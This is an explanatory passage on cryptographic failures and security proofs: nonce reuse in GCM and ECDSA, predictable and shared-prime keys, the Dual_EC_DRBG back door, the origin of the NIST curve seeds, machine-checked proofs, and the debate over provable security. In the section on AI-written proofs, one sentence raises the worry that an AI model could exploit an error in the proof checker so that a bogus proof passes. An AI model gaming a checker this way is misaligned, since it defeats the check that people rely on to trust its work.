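Unlike in ECDSA, the nonce in the encryption method GCM can be public and predictable as long as it never repeats. A repeated nonce reveals how two messages differ, as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. In 2006 Antoine Joux pointed out that repeating a nonce also lets an attacker forge messages.

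GCM computes its tags with a secret value H, which stays the same for as long as the key does. If a message fills one block and its ciphertext is C, the tag is

T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ M,

where L encodes the message's length and M is a mask that depends on the nonce. The multiplication follows special rules, as in OCB2. Two messages of this length with the same nonce have the same L and M, so XORing their tags leaves T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂)·H². The attacker divides by C₁ ⊕ C₂ to get H², and under these rules every value has exactly one square root. Longer messages lead to an equation with several possible solutions, and further repetitions narrow them down.

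Once the attacker has H, they can change the ciphertext C of any later one-block message into C′ and correct the tag by XORing it with (C ⊕ C′)·H², even if that message's nonce is not repeated. This doesn't contradict GCM's security proof, which covers only senders who never repeat a nonce.

In 2016 Hanno Böck and colleagues scanned the internet and found 184 web servers that repeated GCM nonces in TLS, including some belonging to financial institutions. More than 70,000 others picked their nonces at random. Random nonces are safe for short connections, but with 96-bit nonces a repeat becomes likely after about 2⁴⁸ messages, and NIST allows only 2³² messages under one key to keep the risk very small.

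### Deterministic nonces and misuse-resistant encryption

PuTTY was right to derive the nonce from the key and the message, and its developers fixed the flaw by adopting RFC 6979, a 2013 standard based on the same idea. The signer uses HMAC to turn the private key and the message's hash into as many bits as the curve requires. Different messages get unrelated nonces, and nobody can predict them without the key.

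The signer no longer needs random numbers after generating the key, but signing the same message twice now gives the same signature, which reveals the repetition. An attacker who causes a fault in one of the two computations may also be able to recover the key. Newer designs therefore include fresh random bits in the hash. Good random bits give the two signatures different nonces, and the secret key in the hash still protects the signer if the bits are bad.

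For encryption, Phillip Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton proposed misuse resistance in 2006. Their method, SIV, computes a tag from the nonce and the whole message, then uses the tag as the starting value for the encryption. If the sender repeats a nonce with a different message, the tag is almost certainly different, and so are the masks. An eavesdropper learns only whether the sender has encrypted the same message with the same nonce before. AES-GCM-SIV, which the IETF published in 2019, applies this idea to a relative of GCM.

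SIV processes the message twice, which makes encryption slower. The sender also has to read the whole message before transmitting any ciphertext, so SIV is poorly suited to live video or very large files on small devices. TLS 1.3 needs less computation to avoid repeating nonces, because it derives each one from a record's position in the connection. This works as long as the device keeps count of the records, but a device that restarts from an old copy of its memory may use the same nonces again.

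### Keys that other people can guess

Neither remedy helps if the key is predictable. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a popular version of Linux, edited its copy of OpenSSL after the testing tool Valgrind warned that the program was reading memory that had not been initialized. One of the lines the maintainer removed fed unpredictable data into OpenSSL's random number generator. Without it, the generator's only varying input was the number Linux assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 values.

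A given type of computer could therefore produce at most 32,768 different keys of each kind and length, and an attacker could generate them all in advance. Luciano Bello discovered the problem in May 2008, about 20 months after it was introduced. Users had to replace the keys they had generated on Debian. They also had to replace any good DSA key made elsewhere if they had used it for even one signature on an affected computer, because an attacker could guess the nonce.

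A similar error turned up in 2026 in jsrsasign, a cryptographic library for JavaScript. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* reports that when the library ran on a server, it did not find the browser's secure random source, so it seeded the generator for its keys and nonces with Math.random() and the time. Math.random() is meant for uses such as games, and a few of its outputs are enough to predict the rest.

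In 2012 two groups of researchers found that many RSA keys on the internet shared a prime factor with another key. Each of these keys looks normal on its own. For example, the key 143 from the fault attack is 11 × 13, and another device might have the key 187, which is 11 × 17. Anyone can find their greatest common divisor by repeated division. Dividing 187 by 143 leaves 44, dividing 143 by 44 leaves 11, and 11 divides 44 exactly, so the shared prime is 11. Dividing each key by 11 gives its other prime. The same method takes a fraction of a second on real keys.

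Arjen Lenstra and colleagues found 12,720 breakable keys among 4.7 million keys of 1,024 bits. Nadia Heninger and colleagues scanned the whole internet and obtained the private RSA keys of 64,081 TLS servers, about 0.5% of all TLS servers found, and 2,459 SSH servers. They also obtained the private DSA keys of 105,728 SSH servers that had used weak nonces. To check their 11 million RSA keys, they multiplied them all together and used the product to compare each key with all the others at once. This took a few hours, whereas comparing the keys in pairs would have taken about 60 trillion calculations.

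Most of the weak keys belonged to routers, firewalls and similar devices, which often generate a key the first time they start up. At that point they have no keystrokes and little network traffic to draw on for randomness, so two devices can start their generators in the same state and produce the same first prime. If the clock changes or a packet arrives before they pick the second prime, their second primes will differ. If both primes had been the same, the devices would have had identical keys, which outsiders could not have factored this way.

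Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes RSA keys with regular blocks of zeros, which can be broken without a second key. The company found them with Böck. Many came from CompleteFTP, a file transfer program that stored large numbers in 32-bit pieces but filled only 8 bits of each piece with random data. A 1,024-bit prime made this way still had about 256 random bits, far too many to guess. But the regular gaps let the researchers factor a polynomial, which is easy, instead of a large integer, which is hard.

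The primes 2,003 and 3,001 show how this works in decimal. Their product is 6,011,003. Its digits, read in groups of three, are 6, 11 and 3, which give the polynomial 6x² + 11x + 3. This factors into (2x + 3)(3x + 1), and setting x to 1,000 gives back the two primes. With ordinary primes the groups contain larger numbers, so the multiplication carries digits from one group into the next and the polynomial no longer factors. Factoring the real keys takes one more step, because the program also set the top bit of each number.

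The researchers recovered 603 RSA keys and 74 DSA keys from CompleteFTP, plus 26 RSA keys with a different pattern whose origin they could not find. CompleteFTP's developers had unknowingly fixed RSA key generation in 2019, when they replaced their own code with a standard library. But many servers updated since then still used their old keys, because administrators usually generate a key only once. In May 2026 CompleteFTP began to warn users who have one of these keys.

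### The constant in Dual_EC_DRBG

These generators all failed by accident, but someone can also design a generator to be predictable. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was much slower than the others and used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve such as P-256. We write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A. A generator with secret state s does the following:

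1. Compute r = x(sP).
2. Compute x(rQ), remove the first 16 of its 256 bits, and output the other 240.
3. Replace the state with x(rP).

Every point in the group is a multiple of Q, so P = dQ for some number d. Finding d from P and Q requires solving a discrete logarithm problem. But someone who picked d first and chose the points to match would know it, and could use it as follows.

1. Take one output and try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values for the missing bits. About half of them give the first coordinate of a point on the curve.
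2. Multiply each of these points by d. For the right point, rQ, the result is d·rQ = r·dQ = rP, and its first coordinate is the generator's next state.
3. Run the generator from each possible state and keep the one that matches the next output.

From then on, the attacker can predict everything the generator produces, including the secret keys that programs make from it.

The ElGamal group modulo 23 again gives a small example, with powers in place of multiples and no missing bits. Let Q = 2 and d = 3, so P = 2³ = 8. If the state is 2, the generator computes r = 8² = 64, which leaves remainder 18. It outputs 2¹⁸, which leaves 13, and its next state is 8¹⁸, which leaves 12. The attacker sees only the output 13 but knows d, so they can compute 13³, which leaves 12, the generator's next state. From this they can compute the next r, 8¹² (which leaves 8), and the next output, 2⁸ (which leaves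 3), before the generator does.

In 2007 Daniel Brown and Kristian Gjøsteen proved that the output of Dual_EC_DRBG looks random if three problems are hard. They showed that one of the three is not hard when the generator removes only 16 bits, so an observer can distinguish the output from random bits, but they argued that this was harmless for generating keys and nonces. The proof assumes that Q is a random point. Brown had written in 2006 that this assumption was essential, because anyone who knew d could recover the generator's state. In 2005 he and a colleague at the company Certicom had applied for a patent on using points with a known d to give a trusted party access to keys.

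The standard did not explain where its Q came from. A 2004 email that NIST later released described Q as essentially the public key for a random private key, and said that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it. Users could create their own points, but they had to use the standard ones to get government certification. They could not check mathematically whether the proof's condition held, because that depended on whether somebody had kept d.

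Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack at a conference in August 2007. They chose their own Q so that they knew d, and showed that about 32 bytes of output were enough to find the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Programmers had little reason to choose such a slow generator, but the company RSA had made it the default in its BSAFE library in 2004.

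In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016), the reports described a $250-million-a-year NSA program to "insert vulnerabilities" into systems and influence standards, and gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. That month NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and RSA told its customers the same. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. NIST dropped the generator from its draft standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Few cryptographers doubt the case against the NSA, though it rests on documents and the design itself because nobody has published d.

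Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own Q. The company said that a second generator processed the output, but a programming error skipped that step, so raw output appeared in network traffic. In 2012 somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with another point. If that person knew the matching d, they could record and decrypt the firewalls' VPN traffic. Juniper found the change in December 2015. A back door that only its designer can use also puts the designer's own side at risk, because an intruder can take it over by changing a single constant.

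### The seeds of the NIST curves

The NSA also supplied the numbers behind NIST's standard elliptic curves, and after 2013 many people suspected a similar trick. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that each curve has the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a prime, and that the suspicion concerned b. NIST had published a seed for each curve in 2000, and anyone could hash the seed to confirm that it led to b. The NSA therefore could not have chosen b directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

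Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, remembered hashing an English sentence and adding a counter. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him recalling that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023 without finding the exact words, and later that year Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for working out where the seeds came from.

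In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty after Claude traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator that comes with many operating systems. Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing his own version of the procedure. The NSA's program started drand48 from the computer's clock, took 20 bytes at a time, and tested whether they led to a suitable curve. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd attempt.

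The 876th attempt for P-256 also gave a suitable curve, but for reasons still unexplained the NSA did not publish it. About half of all the suitable seeds are missing in the same way. Valsorda allowed for this by assuming that the NSA could pick any of the first 16 suitable curves for each second at which the program could have started. There are about 2²⁶ such seconds over two years, so the NSA could have had about 2³⁰ possibilities. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a weak curve that required 2⁷⁰ possibilities, so the finding rules it out. The NSA would have been unlikely to find a weak curve among 2³⁰ unless the weakness affected at least about one curve in a billion. Koblitz and Menezes had argued in 2015 that a weakness the NSA could exploit in this way would probably not have escaped so many years of research.

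Secret keys made with drand48 would be insecure, because an attacker could try every possible clock time. The curve seeds are public, so the concern is how freely the NSA could choose them, not whether they were predictable. A hash would have been an even more effective safeguard for Dual_EC_DRBG. If the NSA had derived Q by hashing a published seed, it would not have known d for any seed, however many it tried.

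Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, Bernstein's rival design, on which X25519 is based. But a curve's origin doesn't affect how hard discrete logarithms are in general, and Valsorda's later suspicion about 256-bit curves applies to both P-256 and Curve25519.

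## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave open

Errors in published security proofs often lasted for years because nobody had checked every step. A program can check every step if researchers write the proof in a sufficiently precise language, and a proof that passes is called machine-checked.

Computers can check proofs of three kinds of claim in cryptography: that a scheme such as OAEP is secure, that a whole protocol such as TLS is secure, and that a program computes what its specification describes. People call all three formal verification, but proving one claim does not prove the others. For example, a proof that OAEP is secure does not rule out bugs that make an implementation insecure, and a program can match its specification even if the scheme it implements is insecure.

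### A proof as a series of games

Researchers usually write the proof as a series of games, each slightly different from the one before. The series starts with the real security game and ends with one in which the adversary can only guess. If each change affects the adversary's chance of winning by at most a small amount, the adversary's advantage in the real game is at most the sum of those amounts.

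The proof for ElGamal needs three games.

1. Game 0 is the IND-CPA game. The challenger flips a coin to choose a message m_b and sends the ciphertext (gʳ, gˣʳ·m_b).
2. In Game 1, the challenger replaces the mask gˣʳ with gᶻ, for a random z.
3. In Game 2, the challenger leaves out the message and sends (gʳ, gᶻ).

The ciphertext in Game 2 does not depend on the coin, so the adversary wins exactly half the time.

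The change from Game 0 to Game 1 relies on the DDH assumption. The tool checks that the two games are the same program, one run on a genuine triple and the other on a random triple. The rest of the program must not use x or r, because the reduction is not given them. The change then alters the adversary's probability of winning by at most the advantage of some efficient algorithm against DDH.

The change from Game 1 to Game 2 should make no difference at all. The person writing the proof shows this by pairing each random choice in one game with a choice in the other that gives the adversary the same values. For example, take the group modulo 23 with g = 2, and suppose the message is 4. If z is 7 in Game 1, the second number is 2⁷ × 4 = 512, which is 6 modulo 23. Setting z to 9 in Game 2 gives the same number, because 2⁹ is also 512. Each z in Game 1 therefore pairs with z + 2 in Game 2, and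 the tool checks that this pairing is one-to-one and that the adversary cannot see any difference.

Other changes matter only if some unlikely event occurs, and the tool then requires a bound on that event's probability. The original argument for OAEP missed a case that needed such a bound, and none exists for trapdoor permutations in general.

In EasyCrypt, a widely used tool, people invent the games and the pairings, and the tool checks each step using programs that prove simple logical statements automatically. CryptoVerif can search for the series of games itself, using rules for rewriting one game into another, and it adds up how much each step could change the attacker's chance of success. Blanchet (2011), who developed CryptoVerif, notes that the underlying model ignores timing, power consumption and physical attacks on smart cards.

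### Koblitz's objections to an automated proof

Blanchet and Pointcheval, in *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games* (2006), used this method to prove full-domain hash signatures secure. The program seemed to have reconstructed Bellare and Rogaway's proof. Neal Koblitz compared the two and found the automated one far less satisfactory, for reasons that Koblitz and Menezes list:

- It formalized an intuitive argument but gave no reduction that answers the forger's queries.
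- It lost the same factor as Bellare and Rogaway's proof, the number of hash queries, but only because it allowed for some values being easier to invert than others.
- It was unclear whether the program could be modified to give Coron's better bound.
- The probabilities in the proof were not the appropriate ones if a significant fraction of keys is weak.
- The program had 14,800 lines of code.

The length of the program matters because an error could make it accept a false proof. Three years later, Zanella Béguelin and colleagues used a different tool, CertiCrypt, to show that a computer can check Coron's reduction. CertiCrypt is built on Coq (now called Rocq), a general proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel does the final checking. But people had to write the argument, so this was not the automation Koblitz had criticized.

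In *Another look at automated theorem-proving. II*, Koblitz (2011) then examined automated proofs for OAEP, hashed ElGamal and an identity-based encryption scheme. In their later survey, he and Menezes still considered it an open question whether such proofs save human effort or are more reliable than well-written proofs by people.

### Verified proofs of schemes and protocols

In 2011 Gilles Barthe and three colleagues used CertiCrypt to check a proof that OAEP is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks when used with any partial-domain one-way permutation. The theorem still treats the hash functions as random oracles and doesn't cover Manger's attack.

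Work on Dilithium gave stronger evidence that formalization finds errors people miss. A Dilithium signer discards any attempted signature that could reveal something about the secret key, and tries again. In 2023 Manuel Barbosa and colleagues were formalizing a published proof when they found that it did not properly account for how the discarded attempts affect the random oracle. The same gap appeared in several proofs for similar schemes. Barbosa and colleagues found no simple patch, so they wrote new proofs and calculated that Dilithium keeps its claimed security level. They used EasyCrypt to check the proof for ordinary attackers, but did not machine-check the one for attackers who query the hash function with a quantum computer.

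Mikhail Kudinov and two colleagues reported in 2020 that the tight security proof for SPHINCS+ was wrong, before anyone had formalized it. Kudinov and Andreas Hülsing published a repair in 2022. In 2024 another team verified a tight proof in EasyCrypt. The team had to develop a new technique for one part of the argument, which compares four games at once.

In 2024, more than a dozen researchers published a machine-checked proof of ML-KEM's IND-CCA security, together with two programs that provably match its specification and run in constant time. This work connects the security proof to the code, which most projects do not attempt. The proof still assumes that a variant of Module-LWE is hard and that the hash functions are random oracles, which the attacker can query only with an ordinary computer. The constant-time guarantee doesn't cover power measurements or attacks like Hertzbleed.

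Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues wrote and verified an implementation of TLS 1.2 in about 5,000 lines. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the implementation does not account for timing attacks, omits some algorithms, runs more slowly than optimized code and has no explicit security bounds. Bhargavan and other colleagues later used CryptoVerif for the first machine-checked cryptographic proof of TLS 1.3. That proof does not cover attackers who force a connection to use an older version of TLS. It does cover connections that use a shared secret key, so the Selfie attack on such connections came as a surprise.

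### Flaws in libraries sold as verified

The company behind libcrux, a library that includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, advertised it as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes six flaws in libcrux and two related libraries. Filippo Valsorda reported the first in November 2025, and Symbolic Software reported the others from February 2026 onward.

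| Flaw | Effect | Was the code verified? |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a substitute for a missing processor instruction | Wrong keys and signatures on some computers | No |
| Missing check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker can make the encryption keys predictable | Not stated |
| Message counter too short | Repeated nonces after 4.3 billion messages | Not stated |
| ECDSA accepts two versions of each signature | Anyone can change a signature without invalidating it | Not stated |
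| Ed25519 seed altered before hashing | 2²⁵¹ possible keys instead of 2²⁵⁶ | No |
| Decryption error not passed on | One malformed message crashes the program | No, but the code it calls was |

The flaws vary in seriousness. Trying 2²⁵¹ keys is still impossible. Altering a signature does not count as a forgery under the usual definition, but it can cause trouble for systems such as Bitcoin that use signatures to identify transactions.

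The counter is more dangerous. It is in hpke-rs, a library for public-key encryption that, according to Symbolic Software, part of the Signal messenger depends on. The program was supposed to stop only when the counter reached 2⁹⁶ − 1, but the counter has 32 bits and can never get that high. In the version that users run, it goes back to zero instead and the library starts to reuse nonces, which with GCM lets an attacker forge messages. Nobody can have proved that this code never repeats a nonce, whatever else they had verified about it.

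The maintainers replied on February 12 that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". They attributed the substitute instruction and the Ed25519 flaw to unverified parts. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, they did not mention the other four. The company also says they blocked its account, accused it of bad faith and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted those fixes four days later. Symbolic Software has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it is not a neutral critic, but anyone can check its claims against the public code.

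It then reported three errors in the files behind the verification of ML-KEM. One is in the specification of decompression, which turns a short number back into one between 0 and 3,328. For one-bit numbers, 0 should stay 0 and 1 should become half of 3,329, rounded to 1,665. To round correctly, the formula should add half the divisor, which is 1, before dividing by 2. It instead adds 1,664, a number copied from another formula with a larger divisor, and so turns 0 into 832 and 1 into 2,496. Another part of the specification omits a conversion step during encryption. The third error is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

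The program decompresses and encrypts correctly, so it does not match its specification. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but the build system skipped the relevant proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that enabled them. The project's documentation nevertheless listed the files as verified. These errors do not put users at risk. They are consistent with the maintainers' statement, but only because nobody had verified this part of the code.

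### A forged proof that passed verification

A verifier can also work correctly and still accept a proof of the wrong claim. In 2026 Google announced an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography and concluded that early quantum computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes. Google kept the circuit secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a claim without revealing the information behind it.

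To produce the proof, Google wrote a program that tests a circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counts its operations, its quantum bits (qubits) and its Toffoli gates, which are especially demanding on quantum hardware. The SP1 system then proved that the program had accepted some circuit and reported certain counts. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how Trail of Bits forged a better result in April by exploiting two bugs in Google's program.

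The first bug was that the program never checked whether the code number identifying each operation was valid. It used the number to look up which counter to increase in one table and what to do in a second. Trail of Bits chose invalid numbers that pointed past the end of the first table into the second, so the program performed the Toffoli gates without counting them.

A Toffoli gate replaces a bit c with c ⊕ (a AND b), and applying it again restores c. The program did not check that a, b and c were different bits. If all three are the same bit, the result is c ⊕ c = 0, so the gate erases the bit. A reversible quantum gate cannot erase a bit, and being able to do so made the calculation much easier to design.

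Google's unpatched verifier accepted a proof forged by Trail of Bits that listed 8.3 million operations, 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. Google's two genuine proofs each listed 17 million operations, at least 1,175 qubits and at least 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

SP1 had worked as intended, because the program did accept the circuit and report those numbers. The mistake was to treat the program's acceptance as proof that the circuit was possible. Google fixed the program, and the company's scientific claims still stand. Trail of Bits argues that such systems still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof systems rather than in scientific experts.

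### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to verifying software used to be the amount of work it took. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

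The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that a compiled test program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The programs are single-threaded, run on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and interact with a mathematical model of Linux. The theorems do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, such as a nonce counter that silently returns to zero without causing a crash.

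The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

Nobody could read so many lines, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is unnecessary, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and is small enough to verify separately. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions the remaining worry that an AI model could exploit an error in the checker. People now raise this possibility when they discuss new proofs in Lean, another proof assistant.

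In November Google DeepMind applied AI verification to Signal's cryptography. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the figure at about 6.5 million lines and says the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole Signal library.

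Both projects verified compiled programs, so users do not have to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, a processor type that is more complicated than RISC-V and much more common. Keles points out that users still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. A compiler can also introduce a timing leak, as it did in Kyber, and a proof about a program's results would not reveal it.

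Even when proofs take less work to write, people must still decide what to prove. Anthropic could take its theorems from existing tests, but a statement that a protocol is secure requires careful definitions. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, the company behind SP1, formalized the theory of its own protocols. Succinct found the definitions harder to write than the proofs. The work also exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. The company had claimed that one protocol revealed nothing about the secret, but it could reveal a negligible amount. The error made no practical difference.

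In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also think that specifications and models have become the bottleneck. Keles wants people to state which properties they have proved and what they had to trust, instead of calling software "formally verified". Readers used to assume that a verified system had meaningful theorems, because the work was so laborious that researchers staked their reputations on it. He estimates that AI has increased the amount of such software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than other experts can review.

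## The dispute over what security proofs are worth

Keles's complaint about the label "formally verified" resembles an earlier one about "provable security". In *Another Look at “Provable Security”*, the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes (2004) examined several typical security proofs and argued that the theorem-proof method of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography. Both were insiders, Koblitz as one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography and Menezes as a co-designer of the MQV protocol.

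### A quarrel that began with a word

Koblitz and Menezes objected to the word "proof" because it suggests complete certainty and intimidates non-specialists, who do not expect to read a proof, let alone question it. They preferred "argument", because any educated person can try to understand an argument and perhaps dispute it.

The *Journal of Cryptology* accepted the paper, but Oded Goldreich, a member of its editorial board, objected. He later explained that the paper was not a new technical contribution and that its title should have identified it as a position paper. The authors refused to change the title, so *Editor's Note* (Maurer, 2007), a preface by the editor, explained that it was a position paper. Goldreich (2006) had already called the critique "reactionary" in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He too disliked the term "provable security", but his reason was that a scientist should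 claim only what can be established, so "provable" adds nothing to "secure".

Koblitz (2007) took the argument to the members of the American Mathematical Society that September in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*. He wrote that cryptographers rush their papers, and noted that 103 of the 197 submissions to that year's Crypto conference had arrived in the last eleven hours before the deadline. He also retold the story of HMQV, and blamed the proof for keeping both its author and the reviewers from seeing an obvious danger.

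The society's *Notices* printed angry letters from Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk in December, and one from Avi Wigderson in January. Katz called the article "snobbery at its purest". But in *The Koblitz Controversy*, Katz (2007) granted that Koblitz's earlier papers with Menezes made some valid points. In *Mathematicians vs. Cryptographers*, Schneier (2007) thought the article was a rant but agreed with much of it, including its complaint that cryptographers use the term "provable security" too often.

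### The case for proofs

Goldreich's main argument is that a designer's intuition is a poor guide to what an adversary will do. An engineer can usually rely on experience of normal conditions, but an attacker acts after the design is finished and looks for conditions the designer never imagined. Goldreich would assume that the attacker's computing power is limited, but nothing about the attacker's strategy, and would then require a rigorous argument. Krawczyk adds that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks are infeasible.

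Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, quoted by Koblitz and Menezes, reply that a proof cannot rule out attacks on a real system any more than testing can, because a proof concerns a mathematical system. They are right, and the padding and timing attacks show how different the two systems can be. Still, a correct proof rules out every attack within its model, as the ElGamal example showed.

Defenders also value the definitions, apart from the proofs. In *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, Trevisan recalls a paper that listed seven or more requirements for electronic elections. The list was redundant and still incomplete. A modern definition starts from an ideal election, in which everyone votes in secret and only the total becomes public. It then requires that an attacker can achieve nothing in the real protocol that would be impossible in the ideal one, which covers even harms that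 nobody thought to list.

A formal definition can also be worthless. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, describes a colleague who had a formula meant to show that his operating system leaked nothing. Lipton proved that every function satisfies the formula, so satisfying it was no evidence that the system didn't leak. The colleague was not embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula to prove. Lipton thought that Koblitz had made some serious points.

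Every security proof needs assumptions, but Goldreich argues that a proof is still better than simply assuming the scheme is secure, because simple assumptions are easier to judge. When researchers first defined zero-knowledge proofs, they doubted that any hard problem had one. They later showed that such proofs exist if some function is easy to compute and hard to invert, an assumption that is much easier to believe.

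This defense works only if the assumption is simpler than the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes complain that many newer assumptions are contrived and that some just restate the attacker's task. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of the field, and Yael Kalai have made similar criticisms. Cryptanalysts also have little reason to study a problem that only one proof relies on. If they solve it, the designers can point out that the scheme is still unbroken and offer a new proof from a slightly different assumption.

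A security proof that assumes a problem is hard is better if solving that problem would also break the scheme. Claus Schnorr's blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without seeing it, are an example. In 2001 he pointed out that an attacker who could solve a problem about linear equations, called ROS, could break them by opening several signing sessions at once. Cryptographers then knew which problem to attack, but it took them 20 years to succeed. In 2021 Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for ROS, which broke the scheme when an attacker could open several sessions at once.

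### What a flawed proof shows

Koblitz and Menezes argue that opponents who say proofs make cryptography a science should also treat an error in a proof as a serious matter. Goldreich replies that errors show only how important it is to verify proofs, which he considers the only way to distinguish facts from conjectures. Katz concedes that mistakes happen more often than cryptographers would like, and Barak expects such mistakes in a young field.

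Barak would ask three questions about any security theorem: what it states, whether its assumptions are believable, and whether its proof is correct. Goldreich accuses Koblitz of confusing the first question with the last. The distinction matters because the attacks on SSH and WPA2 exploited what the theorems left out, SIKE was broken because its assumption was false, and only schemes like OCB2 and XLS had false proofs. Katz is therefore right that an attack outside the definition does not invalidate a proof.

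Cryptographers have sometimes promised more than they had proved. In the late 1990s Victor Shoup wrote that a security proof leaves an attacker only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". In 2001 Krawczyk assured readers that SSL and TLS implementations were safe. Readers who believed such statements had some reason to blame the proofs when attacks were found.

The flawed proofs give each side some support. RSA-OAEP and EMAC survived the discovery of errors in their proofs, while OCB2 and XLS did not. Nobody could have known beforehand which would survive, so Koblitz and Menezes sensibly advise assuming the worst until someone repairs the proof. Their case for relying on intuition is weaker. Inoue and Minematsu found the OCB2 attack by checking a rule stated in the proof, and a design without a proof would have given them nothing comparable to check.

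Bernstein, quoted by Koblitz and Menezes, raised a more practical question after finding the error in the proof about Schnorr signatures with many users. He asked what protects the standardization process against errors in security proofs. There was little protection in the case of OCB2, which was an ISO standard for nine years.

### Whether loose bounds matter

Bellare's *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* describes an approach that applies the ideas of provable security to practical protocols. Bellare and Rogaway wanted proofs detailed enough to give guarantees for particular key sizes. Koblitz judges other proofs by the same standard, and the proof for the Blum-Blum-Shub generator failed it.

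In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård agrees that a loose reduction does not help anyone choose a key size. But he argues that it still shows the design has no shortcut around the hard problem, and that design errors usually create such shortcuts. His example is Bleichenbacher's attack, which decrypts messages without making RSA any easier to invert. Even a loose reduction from inverting RSA would have excluded it.

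Suppose a reduction multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁶⁰. Bleichenbacher's attack takes about 2²⁰ messages, so the reduction would turn it into a way to invert RSA in about 2⁸⁰ steps. That is no faster than factoring a 1,024-bit key, so it contradicts nothing. But a 2,048-bit key should take 2¹¹² steps to break, so inverting RSA in 2⁸⁰ steps at that length would be a major advance. The attack does not become much harder as keys get longer, so a designer who tried to prove the old padding secure would have failed even with a reduction this loose.

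Loose bounds are more dangerous when the attack depends on the size of the system. The attack that finds one MAC key among a million users exploits exactly the factor that the reduction loses. Damgård's argument does not cover this attack, because 80-bit keys are not a design error for a single user. The argument does justify preferring a scheme with a loose proof to a similar scheme with none, as long as the designers don't choose key sizes as if the proof were tight.

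### Whether designers should aim for a proof

Damgård thinks designers should try from the start to make a proof possible. Krawczyk calls this "proof-driven design" and says it can make protocols faster as well as safer. Designers often add safety margins because they are unsure of a protocol, and a proof can show which ones are unnecessary. Koblitz and Menezes want to keep such margins because they may stop attacks that the model does not cover. For example, including the public key in every signed message defeats the standard duplicate-signature attacks.

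Both sides use HMQV as their example. Krawczyk says that trying to prove MQV secure revealed real shortcomings, and that Menezes's correction required no change to the core of HMQV. Some variants needed one extra check and were still at least as fast as MQV. But Krawczyk had omitted that check because of the faulty proof, so keeping it as a safety margin would have been wiser.

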